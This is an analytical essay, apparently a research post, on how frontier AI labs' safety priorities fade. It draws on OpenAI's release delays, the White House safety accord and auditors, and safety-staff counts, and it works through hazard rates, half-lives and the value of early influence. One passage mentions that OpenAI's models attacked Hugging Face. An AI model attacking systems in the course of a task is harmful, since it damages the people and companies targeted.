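In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released its research tool, Deep Research, weeks before publishing the safety report, in which it did describe the tool as a frontier model.

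OpenAI denied that it had become less rigorous. In the framework it published that month, it said it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert investigations where necessary. Faster tests may be just as good, so testing time is only a rough measure of care. A better measure would be how often the results led OpenAI to change or postpone a release.

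OpenAI has postponed at least two releases since then. DW reported that it delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 while US officials reviewed the security risks. Because the government had raised the concerns, this delay is weak evidence of OpenAI's own priorities.

The delay of Astra two months later is better evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily".

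After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused only some of its work. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

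The 2025 framework had a stricter rule for this situation, which required OpenAI to "halt further development" once a model reached the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra continued through August in secure environments. OpenAI could reply that it concluded only in September that Astra was at the critical level, and that it had strengthened its safeguards by then. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. So within about four weeks, OpenAI identified the danger, decided what safeguards were necessary and judged that it had met its own standard.

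OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the delay, and one of its engineers had said at a conference in early August that the company was deliberately slowing down research to improve security. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Its models had just attacked another company, it was preparing to list its shares, and a second attack would have been very damaging. A delay that also serves a company's commercial interests is weaker evidence of a lasting concern for safety than one that goes against them.

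TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who decided on the delay. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but, in the framework's words, cannot "filibuster". The company's leaders appoint its members and can act without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Altman or his delegate therefore presumably approved the delay, and could have approved a release instead unless the board objected. Knowing whether the advisory group had asked for the delay would show whether safety staff still had influence without a veto.

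In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it later paused anyway. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, and new investors were presumably hoping for new products. A pause in general release need not slow training or internal use, and its value depends on how long it lasts. Still, someone who had read only the two companies' rules would probably have expected the broader pause from OpenAI.

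### Published safety research

The number of safety papers a company publishes can stay high after its priorities have changed, because research takes months or years to appear. A lab that cut its safety work in one year could still be publishing the results of that work in the next. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published its experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. By then, according to Kahn's sources, the team was short of the computing power it needed for its more ambitious ideas.

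A count of academic papers can also fall without any cut in research. Brundage and Kokotajlo both complained about limits on what OpenAI's researchers could publish, so fewer papers might mean only that the company had become more secretive. Labs also publish some of their most useful safety information in forms that such a count would leave out, such as Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's account of its monitoring system.

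A count of safety papers would be informative only as a share of everything a lab publishes, since a company that doubles its research staff should produce more papers of every kind. The count should also separate work on the safety of current products from work on controlling much more capable systems. OpenAI shifted its emphasis toward the safety of current products in 2024, and a combined total could hide that change.

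### The White House accord

Governments may now rebuild some of the safety functions that companies have cut. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and agreed on the first deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the six as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

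By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Further deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is not binding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026).

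The accord could lead to reimprinting, the acquisition of new lasting features. The timing is favourable because Anthropic has just listed its shares and OpenAI is preparing to, so both are deciding how their boards and internal controls will work as public companies. If an auditor starts now, the audits could become as routine as financial ones.

The companies may also comply only while someone is checking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have safety teams and could meet the first requirement by pointing to them. The accord could make more difference at SpaceX, whose AI business has had very few safety staff. But a team set up in four weeks to meet a deadline may have little authority.

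Once companies have agreed to have a safety team, its existence also becomes weaker evidence of their priorities. OpenAI now has an outside reason to keep a group with that name, regardless of how much influence the group has. The dispute over whether Preparedness is still a team could become harder to settle for the same reason.

How the companies choose and treat their auditors will be better evidence of their priorities. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and calls for reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. If the other companies choose auditors who meet that standard and let them publish criticism, they will have accepted a real constraint. OpenAI dismissed Korbak over how he had communicated with METR, so the value of its audit will depend heavily on whether employees feel free to talk to the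 auditor.

Laws may last longer than the accord. Williams and Freund note that the labs' voluntary policies became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A lab can't rewrite those laws as it can its own policy, so part of the founding concern may survive in law even if it fades inside the companies.

The laws also provide a way to tell compliance from reimprinting. OpenAI (2026) explains how it meets legal requirements in its Frontier Governance Framework and includes practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework. If the Preparedness Framework gradually shrinks until it requires no more than the other document, OpenAI is only complying. The additional practices have probably become part of the company if OpenAI keeps them when they delay a product and no official is asking for them. So far, compliance is the better description of the White House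 accord, because the companies have not yet had to give anything up to keep any of its promises.

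## Calculating a rate of decay and what it would imply

A rate of decay is easier to calculate from losses of staff and teams than from rewritten rules and delayed releases, which are few and vary greatly in importance. Nobody seems to have published such a rate for a lab's safety imprint, so the rates below are illustrations calculated from published counts. They measure how fast a lab loses safety staff and teams, which may differ from how fast it loses its concern about safety.

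### Hazard rates and half-lives

If the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a remaining person leaves or a remaining team closes, stays constant at h per year, the fraction that remains after t years is

fraction remaining = e^(−h × t)

where e is about 2.718. Setting this fraction to one half gives the half-life:

half-life = ln 2 ÷ h, or about 0.69 ÷ h

With a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, 82 percent of a group remains after one year and 67 percent after two, and the half-life is about three and a half years. The group loses the same proportion each year, so fewer people leave each year as the group shrinks.

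The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. Goldman reported Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by late August 2024. If the 14 exits occurred over the first eight months of the year, the hazard rate was about 0.94 per year and the half-life just under nine months. At that pace, fewer than two of the original 30 would remain after three years. But the exits came in a wave that had largely passed by the end of 2024, so a half-life based on the worst months probably exaggerates the long-run loss. If no more of the 30 had left by the end of December, the half-life for the whole year would be 13 months.

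### Splitting the fall into departures and growth

Departures explain only part of the fall in safety's share of OpenAI's staff, because the company was also growing quickly. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, put its headcount at 375 in February 2023 and 770 late that year. By October 2024 it had about 1,700 employees. Combined with these totals, Kokotajlo's figures imply that the AGI safety group's share of the company fell by about three quarters, from 3.9 percent to 0.9 percent.

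One way to divide the blame is to ask what would have happened with only one of the two changes. If 14 people had left and the company had stayed the same size, the share would have been 2.1 percent. If nobody had left and the company had grown, it would have been 1.8 percent. The trouble is that these two falls add up to almost four percentage points, when the actual fall was only three. Logarithms avoid the overlap, because they turn a ratio into a difference:

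change in ln(safety share) = change in ln(safety staff) − change in ln(all staff)

OpenAI's safety staff fell from 30 to 16, a log change of ln(16 ÷ 30), or −0.63, while its total staff grew from 770 to 1,700, a log change of ln(1,700 ÷ 770), or 0.79. The log of safety staff's share of total staff therefore fell by 1.42. Departures account for 44 percent of that fall and growth in total staff for the other 56 percent.

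The dates do not quite match, however. The headcounts run from November 2023 to October 2024, while Kokotajlo's estimate seems to cover January to August 2024. If OpenAI grew at a steady rate, it had about 850 employees at the start of January and about 1,480 in late August. On those figures, departures account for 53 percent of the fall in the group's share and company growth accounts for 47 percent. The data are too rough to say which was larger, but growth reduced the share about as much as the departures that made the news.

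The calculation also leaves out anyone who joined the AGI safety group. If OpenAI hired five AGI safety researchers during those months, the group ended with 21 people, so it shrank by less than the number of departures.

Dilution can quickly reduce safety researchers' share of staff because frontier labs grow much faster than people leave them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Since 2022, the number of researchers and engineers had grown by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI, 152 percent at Anthropic and 27 percent at Google DeepMind. If each lab kept all its safety researchers but hired no more of them, growth at those rates would halve their share of the research and engineering staff in about twelve months at OpenAI, nine months at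 Anthropic and almost three years at Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and 37 percent in the first part of 2024. If the rest of the lab's technical staff grew in those years at close to its average rate for the whole period, the team's share of technical staff also rose slightly. That average comes from Zeki's total for the period, so it doesn't rule out a jump in the lab's technical staff in 2023, when Google merged its two research groups.

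Growth has also made the founding generation a small minority at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). Even if nobody had left, at most 18 percent of the September staff could have been there 21 months earlier. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a story about the company after its listing, Nolan (2026) sorts the people involved into true believers, effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls". A lab that hires more than four people for each existing employee could end up with this mixture without losing any of its true believers.

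Whether a falling share of safety specialists weakens a company's founding priorities depends on what new hires learn. The effect may be small if the company trains them in the founders' habits. But training takes time, and a safety researcher at Anthropic in late 2026 had more than five times as many colleagues to teach as at the end of 2024.

### How a wider definition turns decline into growth

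In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published in March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson tried to count the safety staff at the leading labs. She counted about 373 people among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI. Olson concluded that everyone whose job was to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called her figure "a rough estimate".

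Mentat objects that the count does not define a safety role. Alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy are different jobs, and a company that counts all four as safety roles will look far more careful than one that counts only alignment research.

OpenAI's figure has some support. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial in spring 2026 that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. He counted the teams for safety systems, preparedness and alignment, the team that writes the rules for how models should behave, and others that carry out investigations. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done. Many of the people he counted would not have met Kokotajlo's narrower definition.

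OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that March, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), so its 200 safety staff were about 4.4 percent of the company. The other three labs had about 173 safety staff among at least 6,500 employees, or at most 2.7 percent. By these figures, taken at face value, OpenAI employed proportionally more safety staff than its rivals did, despite having the worst reputation for losing them. At least as likely an explanation is that OpenAI's total includes kinds of work that Olson did not find or did not count at the other labs.

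An earlier count shows how the choice of definition affects the trend. In August 2022 an OpenAI employee wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that the company had roughly 100 researchers on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, and that researchers made up about half of the organisation. That implies about 290 employees.

| Date | Who counts as safety staff | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
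|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Alignment researchers | 30 | About 290 | 10% |
| Start of 2024 | People working on AGI safety | About 30 | 770 (November 2023) | 3.9% |
| August 2024 | Those of the 30 who remained | About 16 | 1,700 (October 2024) | 0.9% |
| Spring 2026 | Everyone who works on safety | About 200 | 4,500 | 4.4% |

Of the changes in OpenAI's safety staffing, only the fall during 2024 is measured by the same definition throughout, and it rests on one person's estimate. Comparing spring 2026 with August 2022 or August 2024 is invalid because the definition changes between the dates. The numbers are real, but a defender of OpenAI could use them to report that safety staff had grown twelvefold and their share had more than quadrupled since August 2024, while a critic could report that the share had fallen by more than half since August 2022.

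The critic's comparison probably understates the fall in the safety share, because the 30 alignment researchers in 2022 do not include OpenAI's teams for applied safety and for trust and safety. Counting those teams would raise the starting share above 10 percent. On a broad definition, OpenAI's safety staff almost certainly grew in number between 2022 and 2026 but fell as a share of the company. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether the narrower group Kokotajlo was worried about has recovered.

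The 2022 post also bears on the view that employees carried the imprint. Its author had the impression that only a minority of employees would have named existential risk from AI as their main reason for joining, although more would have mentioned reducing risk of some kind. Altman and Murati reviewed a draft, and in March 2026 the author warned that many of the post's claims no longer held. But if that impression was right for 2022, people who joined mainly because of existential risk were already a minority before ChatGPT was released.

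OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with most of the new jobs in areas such as product development, research and sales. It would need about 355 safety staff to keep their share of the workforce the same. With the same 200 people, that share would fall to 2.5 percent even if nobody resigned.

### Ordinary turnover at AI labs

A high rate of loss supports the decay argument only if it exceeds baseline turnover. The best-known retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used public LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The recruits had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

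If people leave at a constant rate, these figures imply that Anthropic lost about 11 percent of such staff a year, DeepMind 12 percent, OpenAI 18 percent and Meta 20 percent. The half-lives are about six years at Anthropic, five and a half at DeepMind, three and a half at OpenAI and three at Meta. OpenAI's ordinary turnover was higher than its two closest rivals' but similar to that of Meta, a large technology company with no safety mission.

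At OpenAI's usual turnover rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months and five or six in a year. Kokotajlo's group lost 14. If each person decided independently, the chance of losing that many in a year would be about one in 3,000. The true chance is higher, since colleagues influence one another and Superalignment's members lost both of their leaders in the same week. People also noticed this group because so many had left. Even so, ordinary turnover cannot plausibly explain more than about half of the exits, so step 3 of the argument looks sound for AGI safety staff at OpenAI in 2024.

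The evidence looks much weaker for an earlier period. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* describes what happened to the main alignment team after Amodei and others left to found Anthropic. Of its seven members at the end of 2020, three had left OpenAI by August 2022, none of them for Anthropic. At the ordinary rate, one would expect two to leave in that time. The post adds that most of OpenAI's interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, stopped after the split. The loss was severe in interpretability but unremarkable on the main alignment team, so a count that included only one of them would be badly misleading.

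SignalFire's data cover all kinds of jobs and only the first two years of employment. They also end before the large rise in pay and share prices in 2025 and 2026. Zeki's newer analysis covers only technical staff, but it measures a different quantity, the number of people hired for each one who leaves. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 researchers and engineers for each one who left, while Meta hired 3 and Anthropic 22. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

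Such a ratio depends on how fast a company is growing as well as on how many people leave. A lab that doubles in size every year will hire several people for each departure even if it treats its staff badly, and a lab that stops growing will have a ratio of one even if hardly anybody leaves. The two effects can be separated roughly, because growth equals hiring minus departures:

yearly exit rate = ln(1 + yearly growth) ÷ (ratio of hires to exits − 1)

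With Zeki's figures, this gives an exit rate of about 14 percent a year at OpenAI and 4 percent at Anthropic. These estimates are loose because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. Both rates are lower than those from SignalFire's data, but OpenAI's is still higher than Anthropic's. Compared with this lower rate, OpenAI's loss of AGI safety staff in 2024 looks even more unusual.

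By 2026, however, top researchers in general were leaving their jobs more often. In June John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found a company, and Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chairman. Current and former staff told Nolan that the reasons for leaving included large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

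One former DeepMind engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and were suddenly asked to build products. This complaint is about a fading founding priority, though that priority was open-ended science rather than safety, and it closely resembles the disenchantment of long-serving staff at the Stanford firms. If researchers with no particular interest in safety are leaving a lab because it has become more commercial, a safety researcher who leaves the same lab may be leaving for the same reason.

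Of the 29 people at DeepMind who wrote the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, 13 had left by August 2026. That 45 percent loss took five years, whereas OpenAI's AGI safety group lost almost exactly the same proportion in eight months. The half-life of the AlphaFold2 group was about six years.

At least four of the 14 who left OpenAI (Leike, Schulman, Kirchner and Burns) went to Anthropic in 2024. Counting both labs raises the number still at a frontier lab that August to 20 of the 30, and the half-life from nearly 9 months to about 14.

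### How long a safety team survives

The same method works for teams. The simplest estimate of the hazard rate is the number of closures divided by the total time for which the teams were open:

hazard rate = closures ÷ total team-months

Superalignment lasted 10 months and Mission Alignment about 16. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness in July 2026, that team lasted 33 months. Three closures in 59 team-months is a rate of about 5 percent a month, which implies a half-life of about 14 months. If OpenAI was right and Preparedness still existed in December 2026, it had been open for 38 months by then. Two closures in 64 team-months imply a half-life of about 22 months.

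Dividing closures by total team-months includes the time that surviving teams have lasted so far, without requiring a guess about when they will close. But the estimates are very imprecise, because very different rates could easily produce two or three closures. For three closures, the 95 percent interval runs from a rate that would produce 0.6 closures on average over the same period to one that would produce almost nine. There would be a 2.5 percent chance of three or more closures at the lower rate, and of three or fewer at the higher rate.

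| Teams included | Closures | Team-months | Half-life | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, Mission Alignment, Preparedness (closed) | 3 | 59 | 14 months | 5 months to 5.5 years |
| The same teams, with Preparedness still open | 2 | 64 | 22 months | 6 months to 15 years |
| Preparedness closed, plus AGI Readiness if it lasted a year | 4 | 71 | 12 months | 5 months to 4 years |
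| Preparedness closed, plus Safety Systems | 3 | 90 | 21 months | 7 months to 8 years |
| Preparedness still open, plus Safety Systems | 2 | 95 | 33 months | 9 months to 23 years |

The starting date of the AGI Readiness team is unknown, so including it adds a fourth closure but an uncertain number of months. This shortens the estimated half-life if the team lasted less than about 20 months, the average time per closure for the other three teams, and lengthens it if the team lasted longer. The estimated half-life would be 11 months if the team lasted six months, and 14 months if it lasted two years.

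The estimated half-life depends heavily on noticing the teams that survive. Safety Systems had been open for at least 31 months by July 2026, and including it raises the half-life from 14 months to 21 on the Financial Times' account. Journalists mostly write about a team when it is announced with a promise or closes in a dispute. Kolter's testimony mentioned teams for alignment, model policy and investigations that hardly appear in the debate about OpenAI. Each year that one more such team has existed adds nearly three months to the half-life based on three closures. Counting a small team that opened and closed without any coverage would lower the half-life, but former employees have talked to reporters about OpenAI so often that missing such a team seems the less common mistake.

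The intervals account for chance, but not for these errors or for the possibility that the risk of closure varies from month to month. All three undisputed closures happened when a team's leader left or changed jobs. A better model might give a team a low risk of closure while its leader stays and a very high risk in the month the leader goes. Mission Alignment's lifespan would then reflect Achiam's career more than how long OpenAI tolerates a safety team.

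Teams also lack the baseline that exists for staff. OpenAI has reorganised many parts of the company since 2023, and nobody has published how long its product, sales or research teams last. If the average OpenAI team has a half-life of 14 months, the same half-life for a safety team is not unusual. Step 3 of the argument therefore has reasonable support for staff in 2024 but almost none for teams.

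### What a rate would mean for early influence

Suppose someone joins, funds or advises a young lab and makes it more careful. If the effect fades at a constant decay rate d, the fraction that survives after T years is e^(−d × T). This is the same formula as before, with influence in place of staff. It shows what would follow if influence faded as fast as teams close, an assumption that may well be wrong.

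A person who gains influence over a lab today might expect its most important decision to come in three years. With a half-life of 14 months, 17 percent of that influence would remain by then, and with a half-life of 22 months, 32 percent would. The interval for three closures runs from a half-life of 5 months, which would leave less than 1 percent, to one of 5.5 years, which would leave 69 percent. The data on team closures are therefore compatible both with early influence being almost gone after three years and with most of it remaining.

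Influence may also do good in every year that it lasts, instead of at a single decisive moment. One can then add up the yearly benefits, giving less weight to later ones according to a discount rate r. The discount rate might reflect a preference for sooner benefits or the chance that the lab closes and the influence no longer matters. If the influence is worth one unit a year at the start, its present value is

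present value = 1 ÷ (r + d)

With a discount rate of 5 percent and no decay, the influence is worth 20 years of its initial effect. With a half-life of 14 months, the decay rate d is about 0.59 per year, and the influence is worth 1.6 years of its initial effect.

The formula changes a good deal if part of the influence is permanent. An adviser might persuade a lab both to run a training course, which the next manager cancels, and to adopt a founding statute that nobody later repeals. If a fraction p never fades and the rest decays at rate d, then

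present value = p ÷ r + (1 − p) ÷ (r + d)

The table uses a discount rate of 5 percent and compares influence that fades completely with influence of which a fifth is permanent.

| Half-life of the part that fades | Left after three years, if all of it fades | Present value, if all of it fades | Present value, if a fifth is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Under 1% | 0.6 years | 4.5 years |
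| 14 months | 17% | 1.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 22 months | 32% | 2.3 years | 5.9 years |
| 5.5 years | 69% | 5.7 years | 8.5 years |

If all early influence fades, a half-life of 22 months rather than 14 raises its value by about half. If a fifth of that influence is permanent, the longer half-life raises its value by only about an eighth. The dispute over whether Preparedness still exists would then matter much less to a would-be founder or donor than whether anything they did could become permanent.

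If influence has a half-life of 14 months, making 5 percent of it permanent raises its value by 60 percent. This is an argument for working on ownership, voting rights and statutes, and for worrying less about who leads a particular team. Arrangements like these preserved Abbe's ideas at Zeiss long after his death.

Few features of a lab can confidently be called permanent. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to assist a rival, but the principles it published eight years later omit that promise. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. The foundation has controlled OpenAI since 2019, though its control has weakened. None of these companies is old enough for us to distinguish a feature that never fades from one with a half-life of 20 years. The difference matters because, at a discount rate of 5 percent, influence with a 20-year half-life is worth about 12 years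 of its initial effect, while permanent influence is worth 20.

A fast rate of decay changes when people should try to influence a lab, but it need not discourage them from trying. If someone adds one unit of influence every year and the total fades with a half-life of 14 months, the total will settle at about 1.7 units, the level at which each year's loss equals what the person adds. It will start to shrink as soon as the person stops. At such a lab, staying for ten years would achieve far more than being there at the founding and leaving. The departure of safety staff would then remove their present influence and also end the work that maintained the older influence.

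### The alternative of waiting

A donor who wants to influence AI companies can give money now, or invest it and try later. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, the economist Philip Trammell (2020) studies this choice in general terms, examining how much a donor should spend now and how much to invest when other donors are less patient and when costs, interest rates and discount rates can change over time. In an interview for Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, he argued that the benefits of waiting can outweigh the dangers, because the money grows and later donors will know more about how to use it.

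Value drift is a change in values that leads people to spend a fund's money on something the original donor would not have wanted. It works like an extra discount rate. If a fund earns 5 percent a year and has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its original purpose, the expected amount that goes to that purpose grows by only about 3 percent a year.

Imprint decay is value drift inside an institution. The main difference from value drift in a fund is that the fund earns interest, which can more than make up for the drift, while influence over a lab usually doesn't grow. An imprint can strengthen over time, but the dissolution of OpenAI's safety teams gives little reason to count on that.

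If the aim is to have as much influence as possible in three years, spending now has to be more effective than spending later by enough to make up for both the decay and the fund's lost growth. With a half-life of 14 months and a fund that grows by 3 percent a year after drift, a dollar spent today must buy about 6.5 times as much influence as a dollar spent in three years. With a half-life of 22 months the figure is 3.4, and with 5.5 years it is 1.6.

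Imprinting theory gives a reason to think early money could meet even the highest of these tests, because an organisation is unusually easy to shape in its formative period. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a seat on the board. By October 2024 that sum was about 0.02 percent of the company's value, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI offering a seat for it. But the seat gave Open Philanthropy a direct voice for only four years, and the most important votes came later. A donor who had waited until 2023 would have had more money but probably no way to use it inside OpenAI.

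Waiting therefore looks best where new chances keep appearing. A donor who missed OpenAI's founding could still have supported Anthropic four or five years later, and today's donors may expect other labs, or new regulators and auditors, to have formative periods too. Waiting looks worst if two or three existing companies will make all the important decisions.

Trammell's point about other donors matters here too. If a lab would have paid for a safety team anyway, an outside grant for that team may free the lab's own money for something else. The donor's influence would then be small from the start, however slowly it faded. A researcher also can't save working years the way a donor saves money. They can spend the time learning skills useful later, but their own values may drift as well, particularly at a company whose shares are making them rich.

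### Why short timelines make decay matter less

Rapid decay most harms plans whose benefits are far off. Ignoring discounting, influence with a half-life of 14 months would deliver 47 percent of what permanent influence would over three years, but only 8 percent over 20 years. People who expect very capable AI soon therefore have less reason to care how long their influence lasts and more reason to care how strong it is now.

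The share of value lost to decay depends on the discount rate. At 5 percent a year, a 14-month half-life removes 92 percent of the value of early influence. Someone who thinks there is a large chance each year that the last decisive choices will be made might use a rate of 30 percent. Decay then removes about 66 percent, because the higher discount rate has already removed most of the later value.

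But the timing within those three years matters. If the benefits come steadily, almost half of them survive. If everything depends on one decision at the end, such as whether to release a model that the company cannot control, only 17 percent of the original influence is left by then. In that case, a person would do better to gain influence shortly before the decision than to rely on what they achieved at the start, if the lab is still willing to let them in.
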